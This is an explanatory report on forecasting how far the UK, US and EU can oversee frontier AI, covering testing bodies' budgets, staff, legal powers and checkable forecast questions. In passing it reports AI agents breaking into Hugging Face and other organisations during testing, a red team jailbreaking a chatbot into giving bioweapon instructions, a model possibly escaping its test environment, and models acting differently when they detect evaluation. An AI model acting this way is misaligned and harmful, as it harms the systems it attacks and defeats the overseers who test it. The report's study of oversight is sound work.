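# Forecasting Government Capacity to Oversee Frontier AI

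## What governments do to oversee frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents that developers build on them, which are systems in which a model carries out long tasks with little human help. The same model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and break into a computer network. Governments worry that such broad abilities create catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass harm from AI, for example through biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI development platform, in July 2026. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, according to *EU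 to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026).

Since 2023, several governments have hired people to test, regulate and track frontier AI systems. How much they can do depends on their government's oversight capacity, meaning the staff, money, legal powers, computing power and access to models that let it examine these systems and act on what it finds. Forecasting that capacity requires knowing what the work consists of and who does it.

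Much of government oversight of frontier AI is testing, which requires specialists. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, uses 70 cyber tasks. They range from problems that a data analyst could attempt to ones that require ten or more years of cybersecurity experience, and eight are at the hardest level. Specialists have to write those eight tasks, check that they can be solved, and notice when a model solves one in an unintended way. The institute also runs attacks on whole simulated networks. Those results need interpretation because when a model stalls halfway, the record of its steps does not show whether it lacked the hacking skill to continue or lost track of a long plan.

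Small choices in how a test is set up also change the scores. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested a Chinese model on standard sets of mathematics problems, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from the developer (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI also reproduced two of the developer's published results to check that its own installation was sound. This work requires people who understand both machine learning and the subject being tested, such as network security or biology, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

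### Evaluation, regulation and national-security work

Evaluation means running tests on a model to learn what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,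 so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

Evaluators also attack a model's safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a "red team", staff who act as hostile users, testing a chatbot that had refused to give instructions for a biological weapon. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it provided the instructions. The team shares such findings with the developers, who try to fix the flaws.

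Regulation, unlike the activities above, places duties on developers and enforces them. On 24 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to companies that provide general-purpose models. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm were also asked about their duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A regulator's staff then have to compare the answers with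 the law and decide whether to ask again, order a change or impose a fine.

In national-security work, governments track threats, including the models of rival states, for their own use. A typical example is the US assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai had published the model's weights, the parameters that let anyone run a copy, so the US testers downloaded them, ran the model on their own servers and compared its scores with those of American models. They judged its overall abilities similar to those of a US model released about six months earlier, and its cyber abilities similar to those of one released four months earlier. The British AI Security Institute, using its own tests, put the gap in cyber abilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These estimates are useful to people who plan a country's cyber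 defence because they suggest how long it will be before today's best hacking abilities become available without the controls on closed models.

Assessing how far behind a rival is uses nearly the same methods as evaluation, and the same people often do both. The two kinds of work differ in the question they address and in who needs the answer. An observer therefore cannot tell from a testing body's growth alone which kind its new staff will do.

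### The main bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the idea of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, who announced it in November 2023 at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in February 2025. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading systems before and after release, and studies questions such as how to control a model that does not behave as its developers intended. It works by agreement with the companies and has no regulatory power, so it cannot fine a developer or forbid a release. Accounts differ on how much the companies show it. The institute says it has "privileged access"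 to their development approaches, while The New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained.

Its American counterpart (the US centre for short) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names since 2023. It started as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a new brief to serve as industry's primary point of contact in the government, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows US science policy. In autumn 2026 it was renamed CAISSI; the new letters stand for "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

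The centre has relied on voluntary agreements under every name it has had. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which allow the centre to test models before public release. Developers frequently provide versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had no law of its own, but a bill to give it one passed the House Science Committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

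The mandate focuses heavily on national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks to focus on, and says the centre will also assess adversaries' systems and search them for hidden backdoors. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd task for an overseer and shows how far it is from being a regulator. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

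The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies that can compel a developer to act. The European Commission established it by a decision of 24 January 2024, before the AI Act came into force, according to the OECD's database of AI policies. *The EU AI Office is Established*, by the law firm Steptoe, places it within the Commission's department for communication networks, content and technology. The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also interview a company's staff and cut the company off from the EU market.

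Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Providers of the most advanced models have heavier duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks they must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not. The European Commission's *European AI Office* also lists promoting AI adoption and the EU's competitiveness among the office's tasks.

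The reach of these powers is still uncertain. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment, and lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). EU investigations may soon provide an answer. On 4 December, the Cypriot news agency ΚΥΠΕ relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI and Anthropic could both expect to be investigated (*Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI*, 2026).

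### Why in-house capacity matters, and the case against needing much

When a government requests information from a developer, it gets documents the developer wrote, and it needs someone who can judge their quality. For example, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on a private software test of its own, which the model could not have seen in training, and found it well below the older Opus 4.6. It scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8. CAISI did agree that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight coding model, but a government that could only read Z.ai's announcement would have overrated it. Z.ai had also published no results on cyberattack skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse.

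A government without its own experts also depends on the companies it oversees to tell it when something has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The complaint may be unfair to OpenAI, which notified the EU under the Act according to a Euractiv headline, but in either case the news came from the company. Sunak made the same argument when he said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". US government researchers run cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national safety standards, as the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) notes in comparing cars with AI, but no government does all of that for AI models.

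Still, a government may not need a large staff, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a small expert team could concentrate on them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers early, called for vigorous enforcement and told Soares that the AI Office should focus its limited resources in this way. The Kimi K3 test lends the idea some support, because the two testing bodies published their findings a week after the model's release and before the date Moonshot had planned for publishing the weights. But working that quickly left them with limited evidence, and the overall cyber score rested on a single benchmark.

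Outside auditors could do some of the oversight work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, and that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Governments already use outside help. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the benchmark used for Kimi K3's cyber score, and NIST invites guest researchers, non-profit partners and job applicants in *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Anyone can audit a model with open weights, but an auditor needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before release, and a private firm that finds a danger has no power to order a remedy.

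The last alternative is to leave oversight to the developers, who know their models best and can act fastest. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Companies sometimes hold back without being asked. In August, Z.ai announced that it would delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai chose the length of the delay itself, and users can strip the safeguards from any model whose weights they can download. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies keep to the American pact. Monitoring would require people who can interpret test results and recognize what is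 missing from them.

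## Turning the question into forecasts that can be checked

Two people can agree on every fact about a government's AI testing body and still disagree about whether the state has built capacity. In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that the US centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings would be muted to suit the industry, ABC News reported, while others thought that closeness to the president would bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. The critics would record the change as a loss of capacity and the others as a gain, and no document could show which group was right.

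*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) calls this "consequential ambiguity". Its test is whether ten people with different values and jobs, shown the same concrete case, would agree that a statement covers it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) applies nearly the same test to forecasting questions, which is whether ten people who read the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome. "Will states build capacity?" fails because it leaves open which states, what they would have to build, how much of it and by when. To fix it, a forecaster has to choose a body, a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source, and decide in advance what happens if the source disappears.

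### The parts of capacity

Oversight capacity has at least six parts. People and money are the easiest to count. Legal powers determine whether a body can demand something or only ask for it. Compute, the processing power needed to run models, limits how many tests a body can do and how long they can last. Model access covers whether testers see a model before its release and whether they get a version without safeguards. Independence means the body can choose what to test and publish an unwelcome result.

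Other writers divide the subject similarly. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) reports that recent work distinguishes gaps in infrastructure, technical talent, participation in international forums and domestic enforcement. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which deals with countries that cannot build frontier models, treats computing infrastructure, legal authority and independent testing as separate goals, and warns that foreign suppliers can withdraw access to the best models.

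Growth in one part of oversight capacity can easily hide a shortage in another. The EU AI Office's new enforcement powers did not by themselves give it engineers who could judge the developers' answers. The US centre had access to models through its voluntary agreements, but by November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. UK AISI has about eight times the US centre's budget but cannot compel anyone to cooperate.

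An average score can also hide a serious gap. A body that scores 8 out of 10 on five parts and zero on model access still averages 6.7, even though it cannot test closed models before release. The parts may not improve together, either. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compared countries and found that different components of state capacity had distinct and sometimes opposing relationships with AI development and with the visibility of AI risks. The evidence is thin (one of its checks covers only six countries), but it is another reason to forecast the parts separately.

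### Growth compared with what?

Absolute growth, the change in a body's own staff or budget, is the easiest kind to measure but probably the least informative, because the companies the body oversees are growing too. If a testing body doubles its spending in three years while developers increase theirs by 60 per cent a year, developers will spend 4.1 times as much as before, and the body's spending as a share of theirs will have fallen by about half.

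That ratio matters most where government and companies compete for the same things, such as researchers and chips. It is a poor guide to how much testing is enough. A crash-test laboratory, for example, has to grow with the number of new car models and the difficulty of the tests, not with car makers' revenue.

Growth relative to need compares the growth in a body's capacity with the growth in its workload. Suppose a body tests 10 models a year, with four tests per model and two weeks of staff time per test, and has just enough staff for the resulting 80 staff-weeks of work. If three years later there are 20 models, each needing six tests of three weeks, the work takes 360 staff-weeks. If the body has doubled its staff by then, it can do 44 per cent of that work.

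The numbers are invented, but the direction is plausible. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that frontier development in China has spread from one laboratory to several, and that agents can complete several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so testers have to do more work before they can trust a result. Automation offsets some of this work, since AI systems can write and run some of the tests. Nobody publishes an agreed measure of how much oversight capacity is needed, so the questions below use absolute thresholds, which could all be met while oversight falls behind.

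### What published assessments measure

Several organisations already grade countries on AI governance, and a forecaster might hope to borrow their scores. The assessment closest to the subject is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. It covers 24 countries and measures "governance readiness", meaning how well prepared a country is to deal with frontier AI risks, using public evidence up to the end of August. The criteria fall under six headings:

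- institutions and organisation
- technical safety and evaluation
- verification and compliance
- risk monitoring, early warning and response
- accountability, including for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- international coordination and capacity building

These headings cover 22 indicators, which are based on 130 yes-or-no questions. The assessors use written rules to turn the answers into a tier for each indicator, from S (the best) to D, but do not combine the tiers into a national score. For the indicator on organisation and resources, for example, the top tier requires a permanent body or post, binding rules for the government's own use of AI, a public budget for AI governance, an audit report since 2024, and proof that the government acted on the audit. About two-thirds of the countries reached tier S or A for setting standards. Fewer than 40 per cent did so for adversarial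 testing and safety audits, and about a quarter did so for incident reporting.

The yes-or-no questions cover whether a safety institute exists and has dedicated funding, but not its size. An institute with ten employees gets the same answers as one with two hundred, and halving an institute's budget would not change the answers. None of the 130 questions covers headcount, compute, government access to unreleased models or the testing body's freedom from political control. The assessment also excludes military uses of AI.

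Two other features would mislead someone tracking government capacity. The assessors count the work of companies, so a country can reach the top tier for adversarial testing largely because its developers publish their own test results. They also accept any official safety report issued since January 2024, so a body keeps its credit even if it has since stopped publishing.

Prabhakar and colleagues come closer to defining institutional capacity. They look for a clear mandate, suitable authority, staff, expertise, stable funding, independence and the ability to coordinate with other bodies. But they score what official documents provide, from 1 to 5, and say that this does not measure enforcement. Capacity and authority together form one of 25 criteria and make up a thirtieth of the default total, so a drop from 5 to 1 would lower a country's overall score by only 0.13 points. Compute is included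 as background and is not scored.

Broader indices measure government capacity less directly. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) takes a human-rights approach and collects evidence of government frameworks, government initiatives and civil society activity. Rost includes UK AISI among six cases and asks useful questions about accountability and the power to halt a system, but none about staff or budgets, and the ratings are one analyst's judgement. These assessments help with deciding what to look for, but they cannot show whether a particular body grew.

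### Five questions and how they resolve

The later sections use five questions, all with a deadline of 31 December 2028.

| | Question | Document that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is UK AISI's annual spending at least twice its 2025-26 level in real terms? | Annual report and accounts of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| 2 | Has Congress appropriated at least $50 million for the US centre for fiscal 2029? | The appropriations act for Commerce, Justice and Science, with its joint explanatory statement |
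| 3 | Does the EU AI safety unit have at least 80 staff? | A European Commission staffing report, or its written answer to a member of the European Parliament |
| 4 | Does a US or UK law let the government require pre-release testing? | The text of the statute |
| 5 | Does most of the US centre's work in 2028 concern catastrophic risk? | The centre's own publications and announced agreements |

**UK spending.** The last full British financial year before the deadline is 2027-28, so the institute has two years to double its spending after inflation, which requires growth of 41 per cent a year. If prices rise 2.5 per cent a year, cash spending has to reach 2.1 times its starting level. People are likely to disagree about which spending belongs to the institute, because the department could pay for shared computers or research grants from another budget. The forecast counts only actual, not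 planned, spending that the department attributes to the institute. If the accounts give no separate figure, a minister's written answer to Parliament can replace them.

One mistake in forecasting US appropriations is to count money that Congress has not provided. According to Roll Call, the bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would authorise funding, but an authorisation only permits spending. NIST's planned increase of $17.0 million for AI in fiscal 2027, partly to expand the centre's work, was a request. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered "up to $15,000,000" for the same year, but its report is one chamber's proposal.

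Forecasters could also read the wrong budget line. For fiscal 2026, according to the joint explanatory statement as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and up to $10 million to the centre. Anyone who credited the centre with the larger sum would think the threshold had already been passed. The $10 million is also a ceiling, and the House proposal would have funded a grant programme for AI chip security from the centre's amount. The full ceiling counts for this question, because a figure net of grants may never be published. Money left over from earlier years does not count, in line with the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

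The remaining problem is that Congress may act too late. Fiscal 2029 starts on 1 October 2028, and Congress often passes appropriations after the fiscal year has begun. COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reports that Congress ended 2025 on a stopgap law after a 43-day shutdown, with the fiscal 2026 bill for these agencies unfinished. A year later, six weeks into fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had only a draft. If Congress is that late again, the answer is No even if the eventual act is generous, and a stopgap law does not count. A second forecast with a deadline of 30 September 2029 would show whether Congress was only late or was unwilling to provide the money.

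Name changes will also make forecasts harder to resolve. The centre has had three names, and a June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Another committee draft provides for a study of moving the centre to a different Commerce Department agency. For every question here, the successor is the body that takes over most of the testing of frontier models, whatever its name. If a government splits the work, the bodies that share it count together.

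**EU staff.** The Commission could publish a total for the whole AI Office, which would not answer a question about one unit. The staff count covers everyone in post, including contract staff and experts on loan from national governments, but not vacancies or outside contractors.

**A testing law** counts only if the statute is in force and lets a public body require a developer to submit a model for testing by the government or an approved outsider before general release. US state laws, presidential orders and conditions in government contracts do not count, nor does a law that only founds a testing centre or makes developers test their own models. An old, general emergency power that a government interprets as covering AI counts only if a court or the statute itself confirms that reading.

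**The centre's aim.** Two readers should separately classify every report, guideline and agreement that the centre dates to 2028. The answer is Yes if more than half have catastrophic risk as their main subject. The joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills would qualify, but the readers might disagree about the wider assessment of GLM-5.2, which also measured mathematics and coding. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend calculating agreement before the readers discuss their differences. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for yes-or-no labels, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone gives 50 per cent and the readers agree on 80 per cent, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A third reader can decide the split cases. The number of documents is a crude measure of the centre's work, especially if the most serious tests stay secret.

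Forecasters also need a rule for missing information. *CruxBench* (2026) instructs the system that resolves its questions to mark one as unresolvable when the data are missing or the evidence is indirect. That rule works for the questions about spending, staff and the centre's aim, and the question about the centre's aim is void if the centre publishes fewer than ten documents in 2028. It does not work for the questions about appropriations or the testing law, where the absence of an act is the answer. A body may also stop publishing because it is in decline, and excluding those cases makes the record look better than it is. Forecasters should therefore also estimate the chance that each question can be resolved.

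### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Someone can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, by giving every question the same long-run average. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards making that distinction. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No, averaged over all questions, so a lower score is better.

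- Forecast 80 per cent, and it happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast 80 per cent, and it does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Exaggerating makes the score worse on average. If the true chance is 80 per cent, forecasting 80 per cent has an expected score of 0.16, while forecasting 100 per cent has an expected score of 0.20.

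Five questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If five unrelated events each have a 20 per cent chance of happening, none will happen about a third of the time, and two or more will happen about a quarter of the time. These five questions are also related, since one serious AI incident could make Yes more likely on several of them. Asking the spending and staffing questions every year, with lower thresholds, would give forecasters more results to learn from before 2028.

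## Counting the staff and money that exist now

UK AISI, the US centre and the EU's AI safety unit together employ perhaps 190 to 280 people. The range is an estimate because the published figures count different things over different periods. Comparing them without adjustment can make Britain appear to spend 48 times as much as the United States on its testing body, when the true ratio is about eight.

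The British budget is the best documented. DSIT, the science and technology department, allocated £66 million to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for 2025-26, out of a research and development budget of £13.9 billion. It plans to give the institute £60 million in each of the following four years, through 2029-30. AISI's website lists "100+ technical staff" and mentions its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times put the total at roughly 100 employees in May 2026.

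The firmest number for the US centre is its budget of $10 million a year, which ABC News reported in November 2026. For the EU, there are several staff counts but no budget figure. The whole AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A New York Times article from September, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), put the AI safety unit at about 40 people.

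In the table, a dash marks a quantity that the following paragraphs estimate or leave open.

| Body | Total staff | Technical staff | Annual budget | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Roughly 100 (probably too low) | 100+ | £66m in 2025-26, £60m in 2026-27 | Staff: The New York Times, May 2026; technical staff: AI Security Institute, undated; budget: DSIT |
| US centre | – | – | $10m | ABC News, November 2026 |
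| EU AI Office | 125 | – | – | Gardhouse and colleagues, for late 2025 |
| EU AI safety unit | 36, then about 40 | – | – | Stan, July 2026; Uuk, for September 2026 |

### The British and American budgets on one basis

The New York Times wrote that £360 million of government money, about $480 million, backs the British institute, and that its American counterpart would receive about $10 million "this year". The article gives no period for the British sum, but it cannot be annual because it is six times the institute's official yearly budget. The ratio of the two sums, 48, therefore overstates the gap in yearly funding.

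It is not clear how the newspaper arrived at £360 million. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the institute would receive £240 million, and DSIT's plans show that this is the same money as the four yearly sums of £60 million. Adding the £66 million for 2025-26 makes £306 million over five years, which is still less than £360 million. It is probably a coincidence that the £240 million and the additional £120 million announced by the government in October 2026 add up to £360 million, because the newspaper's article appeared five months before that announcement. The newspaper's total may include money spent since 2023. A forecaster can use the official yearly figures without resolving the discrepancy.

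The conversion takes three steps.

1. Take the British budget for the current year, 2026-27, which is £60 million.
2. Convert it to dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gave £120 million as $161 million in October 2026, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate £60 million is about $80.5 million.
3. Divide by the US centre's $10 million. The answer is 8.05.

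This agrees with ABC News, which put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. It also suggests that the institute's website, which still lists £66 million per financial year, is out of date. That sum is $88.6 million, which would make the British budget nearly nine times the American one.

A stricter comparison would also align the financial years. The American fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, while the British year starts in April. Half of Britain's 2025-26 budget plus half of its 2026-27 budget is £63 million, or $84.5 million, which is 8.5 times the US centre's $10 million. The exchange rate affects the ratio about as much. At rates between $1.25 and $1.40 to the pound, the current British budget is 7.5 to 8.4 times the American one. The ratio could be higher than any of these figures because the $10 million in the appropriations law was a maximum,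 but "about eight" is accurate enough for most purposes.

DSIT planned to cut the British budget by 9 per cent after 2025-26, to £60 million, and then hold it flat. If prices rise 2.5 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what £54 million bought in 2025-26, so the plan amounted to a real-terms cut of about 18 per cent. The same plans raise the budget of the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards, from £130 million to £145 million.

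The forecasting question on UK spending resolves Yes only if the institute spends about £139 million in cash in 2027-28, assuming inflation of 2.5 per cent. The plan for that year was £60 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million without a yearly breakdown, so how much this narrows the gap depends on its timing. Cost alone would not stop a minister from closing the gap, because the institute's £66 million was less than half of one per cent of DSIT's research and development budget.

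DSIT's figures are also plans, rounded to the nearest million, while the question counts actual spending. Planned and actual spending can differ in a year when the institute cannot fill its vacancies or pays for a large computing contract. In July 2026 a minister said that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. If the transfer happens partway through a financial year, two departments may each record part of that year's spending, and someone who looks at only one department's accounts will see a sharp drop that didn't occur. The question should be settled using the accounts of whichever department pays for the institute in 2027-28.

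Some resources the institute advertises do not belong in its budget. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but other researchers use those machines too, and including that sum would make its budget look about 25 times as large as it is. The institute also describes an "ability to mobilize" more than £15 million in grants. If the grants come out of its own budget, up to a quarter of one year's money pays for work done outside the institute. If partners contribute some of the money, the budget understates how much work the institute can get funded.

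### Who counts as an employee

Roughly 100 employees and more than 100 technical staff can both be right only if the institute has almost nobody in policy, operations or strategy, and its website mentions teams for all three. The newspaper probably used the technical figure for the whole organisation, in which case the total is higher. If technical staff make up between half and three-quarters of the institute, 100 of them imply a total of 133 to 200. Those shares are a guess about how such research organisations are staffed, and "100+" could mean 101 or 140.

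The mismatch could easily produce a false trend. If a minister told Parliament in 2027 that the institute had 180 staff, comparing that figure with the newspaper's 100 would suggest growth of 80 per cent in a year. Measured from a true 2026 total of 170, the growth would be only 6 per cent. It is safest to compare the institute only with its own earlier figures, using the same kind of count from the same kind of document.

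A headcount depends on whom it includes. When the AI Security Institute describes its staff benefits, it separates full-time employees from consultants and secondees, who are on loan from other employers. If an intelligence agency lends the institute ten analysts and keeps paying them, the institute gains ten people's work with no change in its pay bill. Adding the two bodies' headcounts will count the analysts twice if both include them, or miss them if neither does. Contractors' cost appears in the budget, but their number does not appear anywhere.

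GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a course on frontier AI that a trainer named Wallich developed with a colleague at UK AISI. The course has reached more than 400 civil servants, at least twice the institute's probable headcount. It may well help the rest of government understand the institute's reports, but it does not enable civil servants to run a cyber test on a new model, so none of the 400 should be counted as oversight staff.

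Headcount cannot be inferred from spending either. The institute pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent, so its most expensive ordinary employee costs about £187,000 before payroll taxes and office space. Two hundred people at that rate would cost roughly £37.4 million, leaving more than a third of the £60 million budget for computing, contracts, grants and overheads. In practice more would be left, since most staff earn less than the maximum. The institute could therefore double its spending by buying more computing while hiring hardly anyone, or cut its spending without losing any testers.

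### A unit and the office around it

The AI safety unit has 36 to 40 of the EU AI Office's 125 staff, or about 30 per cent. The office has five other units, and its work includes promoting excellence in AI and robotics and finding uses of AI for the good of society. Its staff include lawyers, economists, policy analysts and operations personnel as well as technology specialists. A forecaster who used the office's total would conclude that the EU had passed the threshold of 80 staff before the forecast began, although the safety unit has only about half that number.

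Other parts of the office also enforce the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues found that the rules for AI agents fall to both the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, with no clear division between them. Counting only the safety unit therefore leaves out some of the people who would handle a case against a developer, perhaps including the lawyers who matter most once a fine is possible. But that count is still the better measure of how many people can judge test results.

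In July 2026 ABC News reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. There are at least three ways to read this, and they lead to very different totals:

- The 38 are the safety unit itself, described as new because its powers were new. The unit then had 38 people, which fits neatly between the counts of 36 and 40.
- The 38 joined the office but work in several units. The office would have grown from 125 to about 163, and the safety unit might hardly have changed.
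- The 38 were on their way into the safety unit. It would then reach 74 or so, just short of the threshold.

The September count of about 40 makes the last reading unlikely, unless the recruits had not yet arrived two months after the announcement. The first reading fits the numbers best. A forecaster who accepted the story as written and added 38 to 36 would put the unit within six people of the threshold and give Yes a much higher probability than the evidence supports.

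The apparent rise from 36 to 40 in two months deserves the same caution. "About 40" could mean 37, and the two counts may not cover exactly the same people, because Stan described an evaluation unit and the September article described a safety unit. If the rise were real and continued at the same rate, it would amount to 88 per cent a year and take the unit past 80 before the end of 2027. Reaching 80 from 40 by the end of 2028 takes growth of about 36 per cent a year, and the two counts are almost no evidence of whether the unit is growing that fast.

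The office's goal of 140 is in yet another unit, full-time equivalents, which counts two people working half-time as one. If some of the office's 125 staff work part-time, it was more than 15 posts short of that goal. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models proposed 100 full-time equivalents in the safety unit and 200 across everyone implementing the Act. A safety unit that reached 80 would still be a fifth short of what they thought enforcement required.

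Twenty-four companies have signed the code, so the safety unit has fewer than two people for each signatory. Most signatories do not make the most capable models and have lighter duties. Those that do must send the office a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce risks, and a separate report on each such model with its test results and safeguards. Staff have to read all of these documents and decide which claims to challenge.

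National authorities also employ people under the AI Act, but counts of the AI Office's staff don't include them. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly notified the Commission of their single contact points for market supervision, although the deadline had passed the previous August. Germany's draft law of September 2025 proposed 100 posts for its national body, more than twice the size of the safety unit. Those posts should not be added to the EU's capacity to oversee frontier AI, because national authorities mainly supervise high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Germany's would also advise companies and run a supervised space for testing new products. Some of its staff might help with a frontier case, but nobody could say in advance how many.

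### Estimating the size of the US centre

The US centre's staff can be estimated from its budget, with some strong assumptions. If UK AISI has 133 to 200 employees, its total spending per employee, including computing and grants, is £300,000 to £450,000, or about $400,000 to $600,000. At the same rate, the US centre's $10 million would support 17 to 25 people. If the centre instead spent nearly all of its money on staff, at an assumed $250,000 each including benefits and office costs, it could employ 40.

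The true number could fall outside even this wide range of 17 to 40. NIST could lend the centre staff paid from its larger budget line for AI research, and NIST also takes guest researchers. Both would add to the work done without adding to the $10 million. The departures that ABC News reported in November reduce the work the centre can do, as does the lack of a permanent director, because the head of NIST now runs the centre as a second job.

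This matters for interpreting the answer to the question about the centre's appropriation, but not for determining it, since Congress sets the sum in public. At the British rate of spending, the $50 million in that question would support 80 to 125 people, fewer than UK AISI has now. If the money went mainly to computing or outside grants, it would support far fewer.

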